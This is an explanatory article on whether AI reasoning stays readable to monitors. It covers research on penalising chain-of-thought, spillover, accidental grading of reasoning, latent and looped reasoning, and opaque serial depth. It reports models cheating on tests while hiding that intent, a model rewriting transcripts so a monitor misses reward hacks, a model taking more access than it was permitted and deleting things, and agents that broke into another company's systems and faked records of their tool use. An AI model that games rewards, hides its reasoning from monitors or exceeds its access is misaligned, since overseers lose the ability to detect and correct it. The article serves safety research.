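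The model often described these plans in its chain of thought before carrying them out. Baker and colleagues used GPT-4o, a weaker model, to look for cheating. It caught 95% of instances of the two hacks when it could read the reasoning, but 60% when it saw only the model's actions. A monitor this accurate seemed useful as a training signal, so the researchers added its verdict to the reward, penalising the model whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning.

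With a small amount of training, the penalty produced a model that was more capable and better behaved than one trained without it. After more training, the model went back to cheating at a significant rate but no longer wrote that it intended to, which is called obfuscation. The monitor missed most of the remaining cheating.

A simplified calculation shows why the penalty could help at first and do harm later. Suppose passing the tests earns 1 point and a flag from the monitor subtracts 1 point. A model that cheats and says so in its reasoning gets flagged 95% of the time, for an average reward of 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. If it cheats without saying so, the monitor can judge only its actions and flags it 60% of the time, for an average of 0.40. The average reward for an honest attempt equals the model's chance of solving the problem. Early in training, the model almost always says when it is cheating,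 so honest attempts earn more on nearly every problem and cheating falls. But once it has cheated silently a few times, training reinforces that too, and silent cheating earns the most on any problem the model solves less than 40% of the time.

Baker and colleagues concluded that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", giving up the improvement that comes from penalising bad reasoning so that the reasoning stays useful for detecting bad behaviour. The experiment covered only one kind of misbehaviour, cheating on tests, which a model can do with little planning. A penalty might have a different effect on behaviour that the model could not carry out without writing down its plan.

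A later test by Anthropic also suggests that a monitor can withstand only a little pressure. In April 2026, the company reported that its monitoring of RL had detected about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks (ways of earning a reward without doing what the designers wanted). It then asked its Claude Mythos Preview model to rewrite transcripts of the detected hacks to make the monitor less likely to notice them. A single attempt reduced detection rates by between 1% and 60%, but every hack still counted as a severe issue. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold. Anthropic considers the second condition unrealistically adversarial because it doesn't train against this monitor. Training against the monitor would provide the same kind of repeated feedback over far more attempts.

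### When the two rewards conflict

Penalising reasoning doesn't always have this effect. Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (March 2026), in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*, proposed a way to predict when it will. They split the reward into two parts:

R = R_output(y) + R_text(z)

The reward has two parts: an output reward for the model's final output y, including any actions it takes, and a text reward for its chain of thought z. Before training starts, the developer asks how the reasoning text that helps the model earn the output reward affects the text reward. The two rewards are aligned if that text also earns a high text reward, in conflict if it earns a low one, and orthogonal if the text reward depends on something that makes no difference to the output. The framework predicts that aligned rewards improve monitorability, orthogonal rewards leave it unchanged, and conflicting rewards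 reduce it.

Suppose the bank from the loan example trains a reasoning model to predict which applicants will default, and postcodes help it do so. A penalty for mentioning postcodes conflicts with the output reward, because the model scores best by using postcodes without mentioning them. A reward for writing out the ratio of debt to income would be aligned, since the model needs that number anyway. A penalty for spelling mistakes would be orthogonal. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, cheating raised the output reward but writing out the plan to cheat lowered the text reward, so the two rewards conflicted.

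A reward on the reasoning text can cause a conflict even if nobody designed it to hide anything. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a model that must track a coin while being penalised for the length of its reasoning. Say the coin starts heads up, Ann flips it, Ben leaves it alone, Cara and Dev each flip it, and Eve leaves it alone. A model that writes a sentence for each person might use 50 tokens, while one that writes only the coin's state after each turn, "T T H T T", uses about five. If a correct answer scores 1 point and each token loses 0.005, the full version scores 0.75 and the short one 0.975. A model that writes nothing and cannot track the coin in its activations has to guess, and scores 0.5 on average.

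The penalty therefore removes the words that tell a reader what the text is about, but leaves the text that the model needs. Someone who has the question can still work out what "T T H T T" means. But the reward would be the same for "a a b a a", or any other pair of short tokens the model used consistently, and a monitor could then no longer tell which way up the coin was after Cara's turn. The model would still depend on the text, so a test that deleted it wouldn't reveal the problem.

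Kaufmann and colleagues tested their predictions by classifying a set of training environments and then training language models in them. As predicted, conflicting rewards reduced monitorability. Models also had difficulty optimising conflicting rewards, so a conflict creates pressure towards obfuscation but does not guarantee that a given amount of training will produce it.

A developer who expects a conflict can sometimes remove the output reward instead of the penalty. Early internal users of Mythos Preview saw it take more access than it was permitted and delete things while working around obstacles. Anthropic responded with new training environments that penalised such actions. These environments rewarded the model only for avoiding the behaviour, not for completing the task, because a task reward might have encouraged more covert versions of the same behaviour. Although these penalties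 applied to actions, the reasoning has the same structure as the framework, since a model gains nothing by hiding a shortcut that earns no reward.

The hard part of using the framework is knowing which text the model needs. The bank may not know that postcodes predict default, and would then wrongly classify its penalty as orthogonal rather than in conflict. The classification also gives only the direction of the change, so a developer can't use it to predict whether noticeable damage would take ten thousand training examples or ten million.

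### Supervising only the output

Hiding the chain of thought from whatever calculates the reward was an obvious precaution after Baker and colleagues' experiment, but *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2025) showed that it isn't always enough. A penalty on the output can still affect the reasoning in two ways, which *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls parametric and conditional spillover.

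Parametric spillover can occur because the same weights produce a model's answers and its chain of thought. A model trained not to mention cheating in its answers may stop mentioning it in its chain of thought too. Korbak and colleagues had warned about this effect.

Conditional spillover happens because the output depends on the reasoning that comes before it. Suppose a model's answer mentions a workaround 80% of the time when its chain of thought does, and 20% of the time otherwise. If a grader deducts 1 point from any answer that mentions the workaround, chains of thought that discuss it will lose 0.8 points on average, and the others will lose 0.2. Training will then favour reasoning that leaves the workaround out, even though the grader is given only the answer.

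The standard update rule in RL makes this explicit. If T is the reward for the task and P the penalty on the output, the weights move on average in the direction

(T − P) × [∇log p(z) + ∇log p(y given z)]

Each ∇ term is the change in the weights that would make a piece of text more likely. The first applies to the reasoning z and the second to the output y. The penalty multiplies both terms, so it discourages both the penalised output and the reasoning that led to it.

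Drori and colleagues tested a remedy for each mechanism. For conditional spillover, they applied the penalty only to the output tokens, which changes the update to

T × ∇log p(z) + (T − P) × ∇log p(y given z)

The model still learns to reason in ways that solve the task, but the penalty no longer affects which reasoning it learns to use. The remedy for parametric spillover was to use one model to write the reasoning and another to write the output, so that habits learned by the output model could not carry over to the reasoning model through shared weights. Using two models isn't sufficient by itself, because the reasoning model would still lose reward whenever its text led to a penalised output. The remedies gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training did. This is encouraging, because it would be hard to get developers to adopt a method that protected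 the reasoning only by making the model worse at its job. However, two models cost more to train and run than one.

Spillover is a problem for monitoring when the penalty applies to *mentioning* something instead of doing it. If a model stops cheating and therefore stops writing about cheating, its reasoning is as informative as before. *A Concrete Roadmap* describes the harmful case, in which a penalty for mentioning cheating in the output suppresses discussion of it in the chain of thought while the model keeps cheating. The paper says it is unclear whether this indirect pressure could also lead to encoded reasoning, in which ordinary-looking text carries a hidden meaning. Leaving a topic out is much simpler than encoding it, and omission could explain all the spillover described here.

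The framework of Kaufmann and colleagues doesn't obviously cover spillover, because R_text is zero when no grader reads the reasoning. It can still describe conditional spillover, since the average penalty that follows a given chain of thought (0.8 or 0.2 in the example) depends on that text and so acts as a text reward. The developer can then ask whether this reward conflicts with the task. Parametric spillover is harder to include because it depends on how a habit generalises, which no reward formula specifies.

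### Studies that found little or no effect

*Reasoning Under Pressure* (MacDermott, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested how some incentives that developers commonly use affect monitorability, measured by whether a monitor could predict an important hidden variable from the model's reasoning. The study controlled for the model's accuracy. Without that control, a training method that improved accuracy could appear to make the model's reasoning more informative, because correct reasoning tends to contain the correct value.

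Length penalties showed no consistent effect, and neither did KL regularisation, which penalises the model for drifting from a frozen reference model. Deliberately penalising the model for text that helped the monitor made the monitor do worse, but rewarding the model for helping the monitor did not reliably make it do better.

The framework explains most of this. KL regularisation keeps the text close to what the model wrote before, so it is unlikely to remove what the monitor was using. Penalising the monitor's accuracy creates a conflict if the model needs the hidden variable to solve the task. A length penalty may not create a conflict at first, because many chains of thought contain repetition and needless checks that a model can cut without losing anything a monitor needs. The conflict begins when only the text that explains the rest is left to cut, as in the coin example. So finding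 no effect at one penalty strength is little evidence that a stronger penalty would have none, and the compressed model in *Monitorability Is Trainable* did become less monitorable.

The failure to improve monitorability by rewarding it fits the framework less well, because the framework predicts that aligned rewards should help. By contrast, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) reports that rewarding a statistical dependence between the reasoning and the output made monitors more accurate. A model could earn that reward simply by copying its output into its reasoning, so the researchers deleted the copied passages and ran the monitor again. Its accuracy changed by at most 1.54 percentage points. The reward substantially increased copying in only one environment, which used the proof language Lean 4 and where the model seemed to be using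 its reasoning to write drafts. The two studies may differ because of their rewards or their tasks, and the framework does not predict which aligned rewards a model will manage to learn from.

Researchers may also find no change because the pressure was too weak or because they measured the wrong property. This became a practical question in 2026, when two developers discovered that they had been grading their models' reasoning by mistake.

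### Developers' rules and how they broke them

OpenAI says its practice is to keep the chain of thought hidden from the automated graders used in training. Similarly, Anthropic writes in its April report that it does not train against any monitoring of the chain of thought or of activations, with two exceptions. The first was a deliberate choice to have Mythos Preview learn to imitate some examples that had passed through filters with access to the reasoning of earlier models. The second was a technical error that gave the code calculating the reward access to the chain of thought.

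The error affected about 8% of Mythos Preview's RL episodes, all of which involved using graphical computer interfaces, office tasks, or a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases, the code that received the reasoning included preference models, which are trained to predict what people would rate highly. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In April, Anthropic did not know how much difference the error had made but thought it had plausibly affected Mythos Preview's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

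*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, a critical post from 2026, lists two earlier cases of this error. A separate bug in Opus 4.6's training had shown graders the reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also seen the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to prevent this.

Readers of the post disagreed about whether the larger error had put pressure on the reasoning. One argued that it had not, because the reward for a computer task depends on whether the model completed the task, not on its reasoning. In the framework's terms, the text reward would be zero. Another pointed out that a grader's instructions often include general standards of conduct, so even a grader told to look only for completion might mark a model down for writing that it meant to cheat. That would be a weaker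 form of the conflict in Baker and colleagues' experiment. The first argument is more convincing for episodes graded by code that checked only something like whether a file existed, and the second for episodes graded by a language model. Anthropic's report doesn't give the number of episodes of each kind.

The post had praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its own models' reasoning out of training, but OpenAI then disclosed a similar problem. It built a system to detect when graders could see the chain of thought, ran it on past training runs, and found several affected models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories (complete records of the model's attempts).

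OpenAI concluded that the error was unlikely to have done much harm. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that saw a draft of OpenAI's account, describes the two main pieces of evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Letting the graders see the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the rewards they gave, and scores on OpenAI's monitorability suite stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training for another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found the scores unaffected, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

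Redwood Research mostly agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the concern it would otherwise have had. Its remaining concern was about effects that these tests would miss. Suppose the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowered its score only in those. That would be about 15 in every million trajectories overall (1.5% × 0.1%, although the review gives a share ten times higher). The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal without otherwise changing its reasoning, and the monitorability score would stay the same. Redwood Research estimated a roughly 3% chance that the grading had suppressed evidence of this kind.

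Even then, a monitor might still catch the model planning a harmful action, because the training would have removed only its occasional remarks about its goals. Losing those remarks would matter more to an auditor trying to find out whether the model is misaligned than to one checking its individual actions.

Redwood Research also explains why experiments on small amounts of training are hard to apply here. Graders given slightly different instructions might disagree in 3% of cases, so OpenAI's comparison could not have detected a 1% effect from seeing the reasoning. If the whole run used 10 trillion tokens, as the review guesses, a 1% effect on 1.5% of them would equal training directly on the reasoning in 1.5 billion tokens. That may be more than almost any published study of obfuscation has used. OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on the text, all but one of which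 exposed more samples to it than the accident had. These experiments showed little change in properties such as how confident the reasoning sounded. But a model might learn to leave out a rare admission much faster or more slowly than it learned to sound confident, so Redwood Research suggested repeating the experiments with properties closer to the ones that matter.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Before publishing, OpenAI added answers to Redwood Research's most important questions, but it did not disclose how much RL it had used, which is commercially sensitive. Redwood Research says a reader who suspected OpenAI of selecting its evidence would have no reason to be convinced.

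Anthropic revised its account in August 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), quotes its new estimates of how many training episodes had exposed the reasoning. The last column below shows the chance that a random check of 100 episodes would include at least one such episode, if each estimate is right.

| Model | Episodes with exposed reasoning | Chance of finding one in 100 |
|---|---|---|
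| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% |

The critical post had proposed this kind of check and estimated that noticing the error in the Claude 4.6 models should have taken someone a few hours. The table supports that estimate for Mythos Preview, but for Opus 4.6 a check of 100 episodes would probably have found nothing. For rare errors, the post suggests an automatic test that changes only the chain of thought in many episodes and checks whether the reward changes. Mowshowitz treats the percentages as lower bounds because Anthropic says it previously believed it had removed almost all the sources of exposure and then found more. The figure for Mythos Preview is lower than the 8% reported in April, possibly because the new estimates count only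 episodes that Anthropic then trained on.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic now believes that the exposure substantially damaged Mythos Preview's monitorability, though it sees no evidence that the model's reasoning became less faithful. The evidence for damage comes from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. In attempts with long chains of thought, Mythos Preview succeeded unnoticed about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. That rate is still low, and the exposure may not be the only cause. Mythos Preview was also more capable than its predecessors, and GPT-6 Astra's controllability rose apparently without significant direct grading. Separating the two explanations would require a second training run without the error.

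Another of Anthropic's tests gives some evidence against encoded reasoning. When the company replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, the model did just as well. Paraphrasing would probably have destroyed a private code, so the text seems to help because of its ordinary meaning. The test can't detect omissions, because the paraphrase also lacks anything the original reasoning left out.

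These accidents may matter less than the pressures that remain when developers follow their own rules. In the critical post, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models write down significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, and that Anthropic's training is largely responsible, though accidental grading is not the main cause. He suspects that grading the output, as intended, spills over into the reasoning, because Claude models do not distinguish sharply between the two and sometimes do their thinking in the output. He expects this pressure mostly to make models think out loud less when they don't need to, not to make them better at doing difficult work without writing. Redwood Research also thinks that spillover could easily have affected OpenAI's models more than the small amount of accidental grading did.

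Mythos Preview may also have learned from text written by older models to leave things out of its reasoning. Early in training, Anthropic trains its models on transcripts from their predecessors, and it says this chain goes back to models that did have some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

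## Can a model reason without writing it down?

A model can leave a step out of its chain of thought only if it doesn't need to write that step down. Korbak and colleagues argued that long reasoning in a transformer has to pass through written tokens, which would limit how much a model can leave out, whatever its training rewards. Researchers have since quantified that limit, and others have built models that avoid it by carrying their reasoning forward in activations. In September 2026, the press reported that OpenAI had used a limited form of one such design in GPT-6 Astra.

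### How many steps fit between two tokens

The transformer in the earlier example has 100 layers, each performing one step of a calculation. A longer prompt gives the model more material to process in parallel, but the model can still perform at most 100 steps in sequence before it has to write a token.

Each written token lets the next 100 steps build on the last 100, so a chain of 1,000 tokens allows up to 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 sequential steps. Running all the layers twice before each token would allow 200 steps per token. A model could also reach 100,000 steps without writing anything, by feeding the activations from its top layer back into its first layer over 1,000 passes.

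| What the 100-layer model does | Steps in sequence | Longest run of steps with nothing written |
|---|---|---|
| Writes one token | 100 | 100 |
| Runs its layers twice, then writes one token | 200 | 200 |
| Writes 1,000 tokens | 100,000 | 100 |
| Feeds its activations back, making 1,000 passes | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The limit applies only to steps that have to happen in order. To add 1,000 numbers, a network can add them in pairs, then add the 500 results in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. It can also track the coin in the earlier example by working in pairs, even though each person acts on the state the last one left, because the final state depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even. So a transformer may need only a few steps for a task that a person would write out in many.

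Planning probably can't be shortened in this way. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) cites a result from complexity theory that, if some widely believed conjectures hold, no network with few sequential steps can solve the general problem of choosing a series of actions with uncertain outcomes. This supports the idea that a model would have to write down an elaborate plan for sabotage. But the result concerns planning problems in general as they grow larger, and a particular harmful plan may be short, or the model may remember it from its training data.

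### When the model needs the text

If a model's chain of thought only rationalises an answer it reached another way, the model could write almost anything there without changing the answer. Software that has to calculate a loan applicant's debts in writing to reach a decision has much less freedom over what it writes.

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues tested whether a model can evade a monitor when it needs to write out its reasoning, in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (July 2025). According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, they used settings in which a model could perform well only with a chain of thought, then looked for prompts that would let it keep performing well while a monitor missed the behaviour it was looking for. The models struggled to perform well and evade the monitor at the same time. METR ran a similar test in its work on informative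 but unfaithful reasoning and got a similar result.

These results support Korbak's argument that tests on easy questions have overstated the evidence that written reasoning is unfaithful. But both studies relied on finding the right prompt, and training might work even if prompting doesn't. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that transformers can in theory hide messages in text undetectably, and they expect that fine-tuning would eventually teach a model to do this.

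The text a model needs to write to do a task may also look harmless. Suppose a model plans to copy a company's customer records to an outside server. It may have to write down file sizes, server names and the order of the transfers, but someone making a routine backup would write the same notes, and the model doesn't need to write down why it is copying the records. Bürger and colleagues found omissions of this kind in their thyroid task, where the model needed its chain of thought but still left out facts that had influenced the diagnosis. The argument from necessity is therefore strongest for harmful acts whose planning would look harmful when written down.

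### Thoughts that never become words

In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced Coconut, a method that lets a language model reason without writing tokens. The model works as usual until it reaches a marker that opens the reasoning. It then feeds its last-layer activations, which they call a continuous thought, directly into its first layer as the next input. After a set number of these thoughts, a second marker returns the model to ordinary text.

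Hao and colleagues argue that language is an inefficient medium for reasoning. Most words in a chain of thought only make it fluent and a few require difficult planning, but a model uses nearly the same amount of computation for each. Writing a token also commits the model to one next step. A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries at most 17 bits of information, whereas 4,000 activations stored at 16 bits each can hold 64,000. A continuous thought, which is made of such activations, can therefore keep several possible next steps open at once.

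The researchers started with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and trained it on problems with written solutions. They then replaced the first written step of each solution with one or two continuous thoughts, later the first two steps, and so on until no written reasoning was left. The loss covered only the remaining text, so a thought had to help the model predict that text but did not have to resemble the step it had replaced. This setup resembles a jointly trained concept bottleneck with the weight on concept accuracy set to zero.

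The table compares Coconut with other ways of training the same model. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. ProsQA contains logic puzzles about invented categories, in which the model must find a path through many linked statements.

| Training | GSM8K, correct | ProsQA, correct | ProsQA, average tokens or thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% | 77.5% | 49.4 |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% | 14.2 |
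| Same schedule, but no continuous thoughts | 21.6% | 95.5% | 8.2 |
| Earlier method that removes written steps gradually | 30.0% | 98.2% | 8.2 |
| Answers only | 16.5% | 76.7% | 8.2 |

On the mathematics problems, continuous thoughts gave about two-thirds of the improvement that written reasoning gave. Coconut did much better on ProsQA, where it beat written reasoning by almost 20 percentage points with less than a third of the tokens. A model trained on the same schedule without any continuous thoughts did nearly as well, so most of that gain came from gradually removing the written steps, not from reasoning in activations. Hao and colleagues suggest that computing capacity may not have been the bottleneck on the logic puzzles.

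Coconut also needed written reasoning to learn from. When the researchers trained it with continuous thoughts from the start, it solved only 14.4% of the mathematics problems, fewer than the model trained on answers alone. Training is also hard to parallelize because each thought is computed from the one before it, while an ordinary transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once.

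An auditor of such a system would have the question, a series of long lists of numbers, and the answer. Hao and colleagues recovered part of the missing reasoning by stopping the model after one or two thoughts, making it continue in words, and recording the probability of each possible next word. In one puzzle about someone called Alex, the most likely category after the first thought was "lempus", at 0.33. After the second, it was "rorpus", at 0.87, which the model could reach only through a first step other than "lempus". The model seems to have kept several paths open and then narrowed them down, as Hao and colleagues had hoped. On a mathematics problem, the first thought decoded into intermediate values of the calculation.

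These readings show what the model was about to write, which may be only a small part of what a thought contains. The model was also tiny, used only a few thoughts, and had learned to use them in place of written steps. Training a larger model with rewards over thousands of thoughts would put no comparable pressure on those thoughts to stay close to words.

### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, runs some of its layers several times before writing each token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained one with 3.5 billion parameters. It has two layers that run first, four that repeat, and two that run last. With 50 loops, each token passes through 2 + 4 × 50 + 2 = 204 layers in sequence, although the model stores weights for only eight.

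Geiping and colleagues call their model a proof of concept, but report that extra loops dramatically improved its performance on reasoning tasks. It needed no special training data and didn't have to put the extra reasoning into words. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), a later paper on looped models, describes the model's effective computation at 50 loops as comparable to that of a 50-billion-parameter model. The model's scores on a test of common sense mostly stopped improving after about eight loops, while its scores on mathematics and programming continued to rise.

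According to *LoopCoder-v2*, each loop adds another full pass through the repeated layers, so the model takes longer to produce a token. Standard software also stores a separate set of intermediate results for every loop, which can take more memory than small devices have. However, *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) points out that a written chain of thought takes up more of the model's context as the reasoning grows, whereas extra loops take up none.

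A looped model can still write a chain of thought for an auditor to read, but the auditor can't read the computation the model does between tokens. Looping 100 layers twice hides no more sequential computation than using 200 ordinary layers, so a model with a few loops differs from an ordinary one in degree. Loops are easier to add than layers, though, because a model like Geiping and colleagues' can run more of them after training without new weights.

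Some designs keep the text but still allow long hidden reasoning. The full-bandwidth transformer, for example, passes the last layer's activations to the next step together with the written token. Its text may look normal while separate reasoning continues in the activations across the whole context. This is the same kind of side channel found in concept bottlenecks, but here it can grow with every token. A looped model can acquire a similar path if its early layers can read results that later layers stored for previous tokens. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, discussed below, estimates that the hidden depth of that variant would also grow in proportion to the number of tokens.

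### Measuring the depth hidden from the text

Counting layers is a crude way to compare these designs, because engineers don't agree on what counts as a layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead break a network down into basic operations on one or two numbers. They define opaque serial depth as the longest chain of such operations between one readable point and the next. For example, a unit that multiplies four inputs by their weights, adds the results and applies a fixed operation has a depth of 4. The multiplications happen in parallel and count as 1, adding the four results in pairs takes 2 steps, and the fixed operation adds 1.

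By this measure, the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models, with 1 billion parameters, has a depth of at most 4,490, and the largest, with 27 billion, has a depth of at most 11,662. These are upper bounds because there may be a shorter way to compute the same function. The length of the text has very little effect on depth, and doubling it adds only 20 operations for the largest model.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, published a version of this measure in November. For a standard transformer, they give the approximation

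depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d the number of activations that represent each token, and S the number of tokens in the context. The brackets mean rounding up. With 100 layers, 8,192 activations and 131,072 tokens, the depth is 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. Looping the layers twice would double it to 17,200. Reasoning through 1,000 continuous thoughts would raise it to 8.6 million.

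Among open-source models that write out a chain of thought, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000, and they report that depth has grown slowly in recent years. Developers have made models reason for longer mainly by having them write more. A switch to continuous thoughts would therefore be easy to detect with this measure, but a model with a modest amount of looping would be harder to distinguish from a large ordinary one.

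Deciding what counts as readable is harder. Under Sheffield and colleagues' rule, text counts if its tokens got their meanings from pretraining on material that people can understand, the developer has not added tokens that lack such meanings, and the model has not been altered to treat the tokens as some other kind of data. The rule excludes models that reason in newly invented tokens, as well as a model that turns its activations into paragraphs and back again at every step, because those paragraphs could become an arbitrary code.

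Ordinary RL does not change a model's depth, even if it turns the chain of thought into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues designed the measure this way so that a developer could calculate depth before training a model and use it to decide whether to go ahead. But Baker and colleagues' coding model therefore had the same depth after it learned to cheat silently as when it wrote down its plans. Depth limits how much reasoning a model can do between tokens, and it doesn't measure how honest or complete those tokens are.

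Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma is a text diffusion model, which produces many tokens at once and revises them over a series of steps. Its measured depth depends on a judgement about whether the intermediate drafts count as readable. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated that it is about 1.1 times as deep as a comparable Gemma 4 model if they do, and up to about 48 times as deep if they don't. The model usually stops early, so the higher figure is about a third of that in practice. Sheffield and colleagues class the model as deep because it passes activations from step to step along with the text.

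The measure can also raise false alarms. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high depth for its number of layers, which Sheffield and colleagues attribute to a flaw in their definition. The model performs some long sequences of very small calculations that add depth but little computing power. They are somewhat more concerned about the high depth of another model, Kimi-K3.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

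When The Information reported at the start of September 2026 that Astra used recurrent depth, nobody outside OpenAI knew how much. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...*, says the technique applies to only part of the model. OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute have both examined Astra's written reasoning, so Kahn's statement that a looped model's only natural-language output is its final answer can't be true of Astra.

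Before the system card appeared, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the reported design might be the "single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He accepted that the amount of hidden reasoning seemed limited and that Astra probably still relied on its chain of thought to some extent. He mainly feared that OpenAI would keep increasing the hidden part until the model reasoned almost entirely in activations. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research similarly argued that the design would let OpenAI increase the recurrence massively, which would destroy chain-of-thought monitoring.

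Greenblatt had helped investigate an attack in July, in which a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought to work out what had happened. He noted that the agents had faked some records of their own tool use. He argued that if the agents had been capable of extensive hidden reasoning, they could have invented a consistent false account without leaving signs of it in their text.

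Several of the experts Kahn cites worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, told OpenAI that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. He called for an industry-wide standard.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the computation graphs of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, had a depth "within a factor of two of GPT-4". A computation graph is the network of operations a model performs, and its depth is roughly what Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure. Pachocki said he wanted to prevent confused reporting from starting a race towards models that can't be monitored. He agreed that monitoring was becoming harder, but for reasons that did not depend on architecture.

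If Pachocki's figure is right, it rules out the worst interpretation of the reports, since a model that reasoned through hundreds of continuous thoughts would be hundreds of times as deep as GPT-4. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and auditors also need to know how Astra compares with the models it replaced. Sheffield and colleagues consider it plausible that OpenAI's best models before Astra were about as deep as GPT-4, or somewhat shallower. If GPT-4's depth is set at 100, Astra's could be just under 200, or about three times that of a predecessor at 67. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors, and that even a doubling would match years of normal growth. Greenblatt co-wrote the paper, so their estimate isn't an independent check on his fears.

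The two sides' main claims are compatible. Pachocki described the depth OpenAI had used so far, while Greenblatt and Shlegeris worried about what OpenAI or its competitors might do next. Sheffield and colleagues recommend publishing the depth of each new model, which would let outsiders track any changes. According to Kahn, Pachocki promised to share more about Astra's architecture later.

The commercial pressure to add loops is also uncertain. Kahn reports that looped transformers have matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. *SMELT*, a September 2026 study, compared the two designs when they had roughly equal computation per token, parameter counts and memory use. It estimated that looping saved only 6.8% to 18% of training computation. Savings of that size would still tempt developers, but developers could give them up much more easily.

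### What Astra can do without writing

A model's depth limits how much hidden reasoning it can do, and no-CoT tests show how much it does within that limit. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra mathematics competition problems to answer without any written reasoning. OpenAI reports the result as a time horizon, which is the length of problem a model solves half the time, measured by how long the problem takes a person. The institute estimated 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra, more than eight times as long.

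The institute had limited time for testing, and it warned that contamination might have inflated Astra's figure. If similar problems appeared in Astra's training data, the model could have remembered some answers without working them out, and remembering takes few sequential steps. Even without contamination, an estimate of half an hour would not mean that Astra can plan half an hour's worth of sabotage unseen. People may spend much of their time on a competition problem doing algebra that a network can do quickly or in parallel. The institute also did not test whether Astra could complete long tasks while evading a monitor.

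A model can learn to use the same depth better, so the jump is not necessarily a sign of extra depth. In Hao and colleagues' comparison, gradually removing the written steps during training raised GPT-2's score on school mathematics without a chain of thought from 16.5% to 30.0%, with the same number of layers. This result fits Pachocki's view that monitoring would become harder even without changes to architecture, and OpenAI's November finding that better pretraining improves reasoning without a chain of thought. A model could therefore come to need less written reasoning even if its developer kept its depth constant.

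The institute also found that Astra's written reasoning was generally understandable but more compressed than Sol's, with more phrases whose meaning was unclear. Some of these would probably make sense to a reader with the right context. Preliminary evidence suggested that the text became less legible in the later turns of longer tasks, where an auditor would most expect the model to need to reason in writing.

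## What does it cost to keep a representation readable?

A developer whose model has begun to write less, or less clearly, can train it to write more readably, replace it with a smaller model that reasons for longer, or build a network with simpler internals. Each option reduces accuracy or requires more computing power or human effort. Well before anyone monitored a chain of thought, researchers disagreed about how large these tradeoffs have to be.

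### Rudin's argument

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputed the common belief that the most accurate models have to be the hardest to interpret. She concentrated on data whose columns already mean something, such as a person's age or number of previous offences. She argued that complicated and simple models often perform about equally well on such data after careful preparation.

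One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A short list of rules, which a defendant can check against his own record, was about as accurate on data from Florida. The rules predicted a new arrest for anyone with more than three previous offences, for men aged 18 to 20, and for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences.

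Rudin's general reason is that many models usually fit the same data about equally well. If that set of good models is large, it probably includes a simple one. She acknowledged that finding it can be a hard computing problem and may need an expert's help. She also objected to the usual alternative of keeping the complicated model and adding a second one to explain it. An explanation that always agreed with the original model would make the original unnecessary, so any simpler explanation must be wrong about it in some cases.

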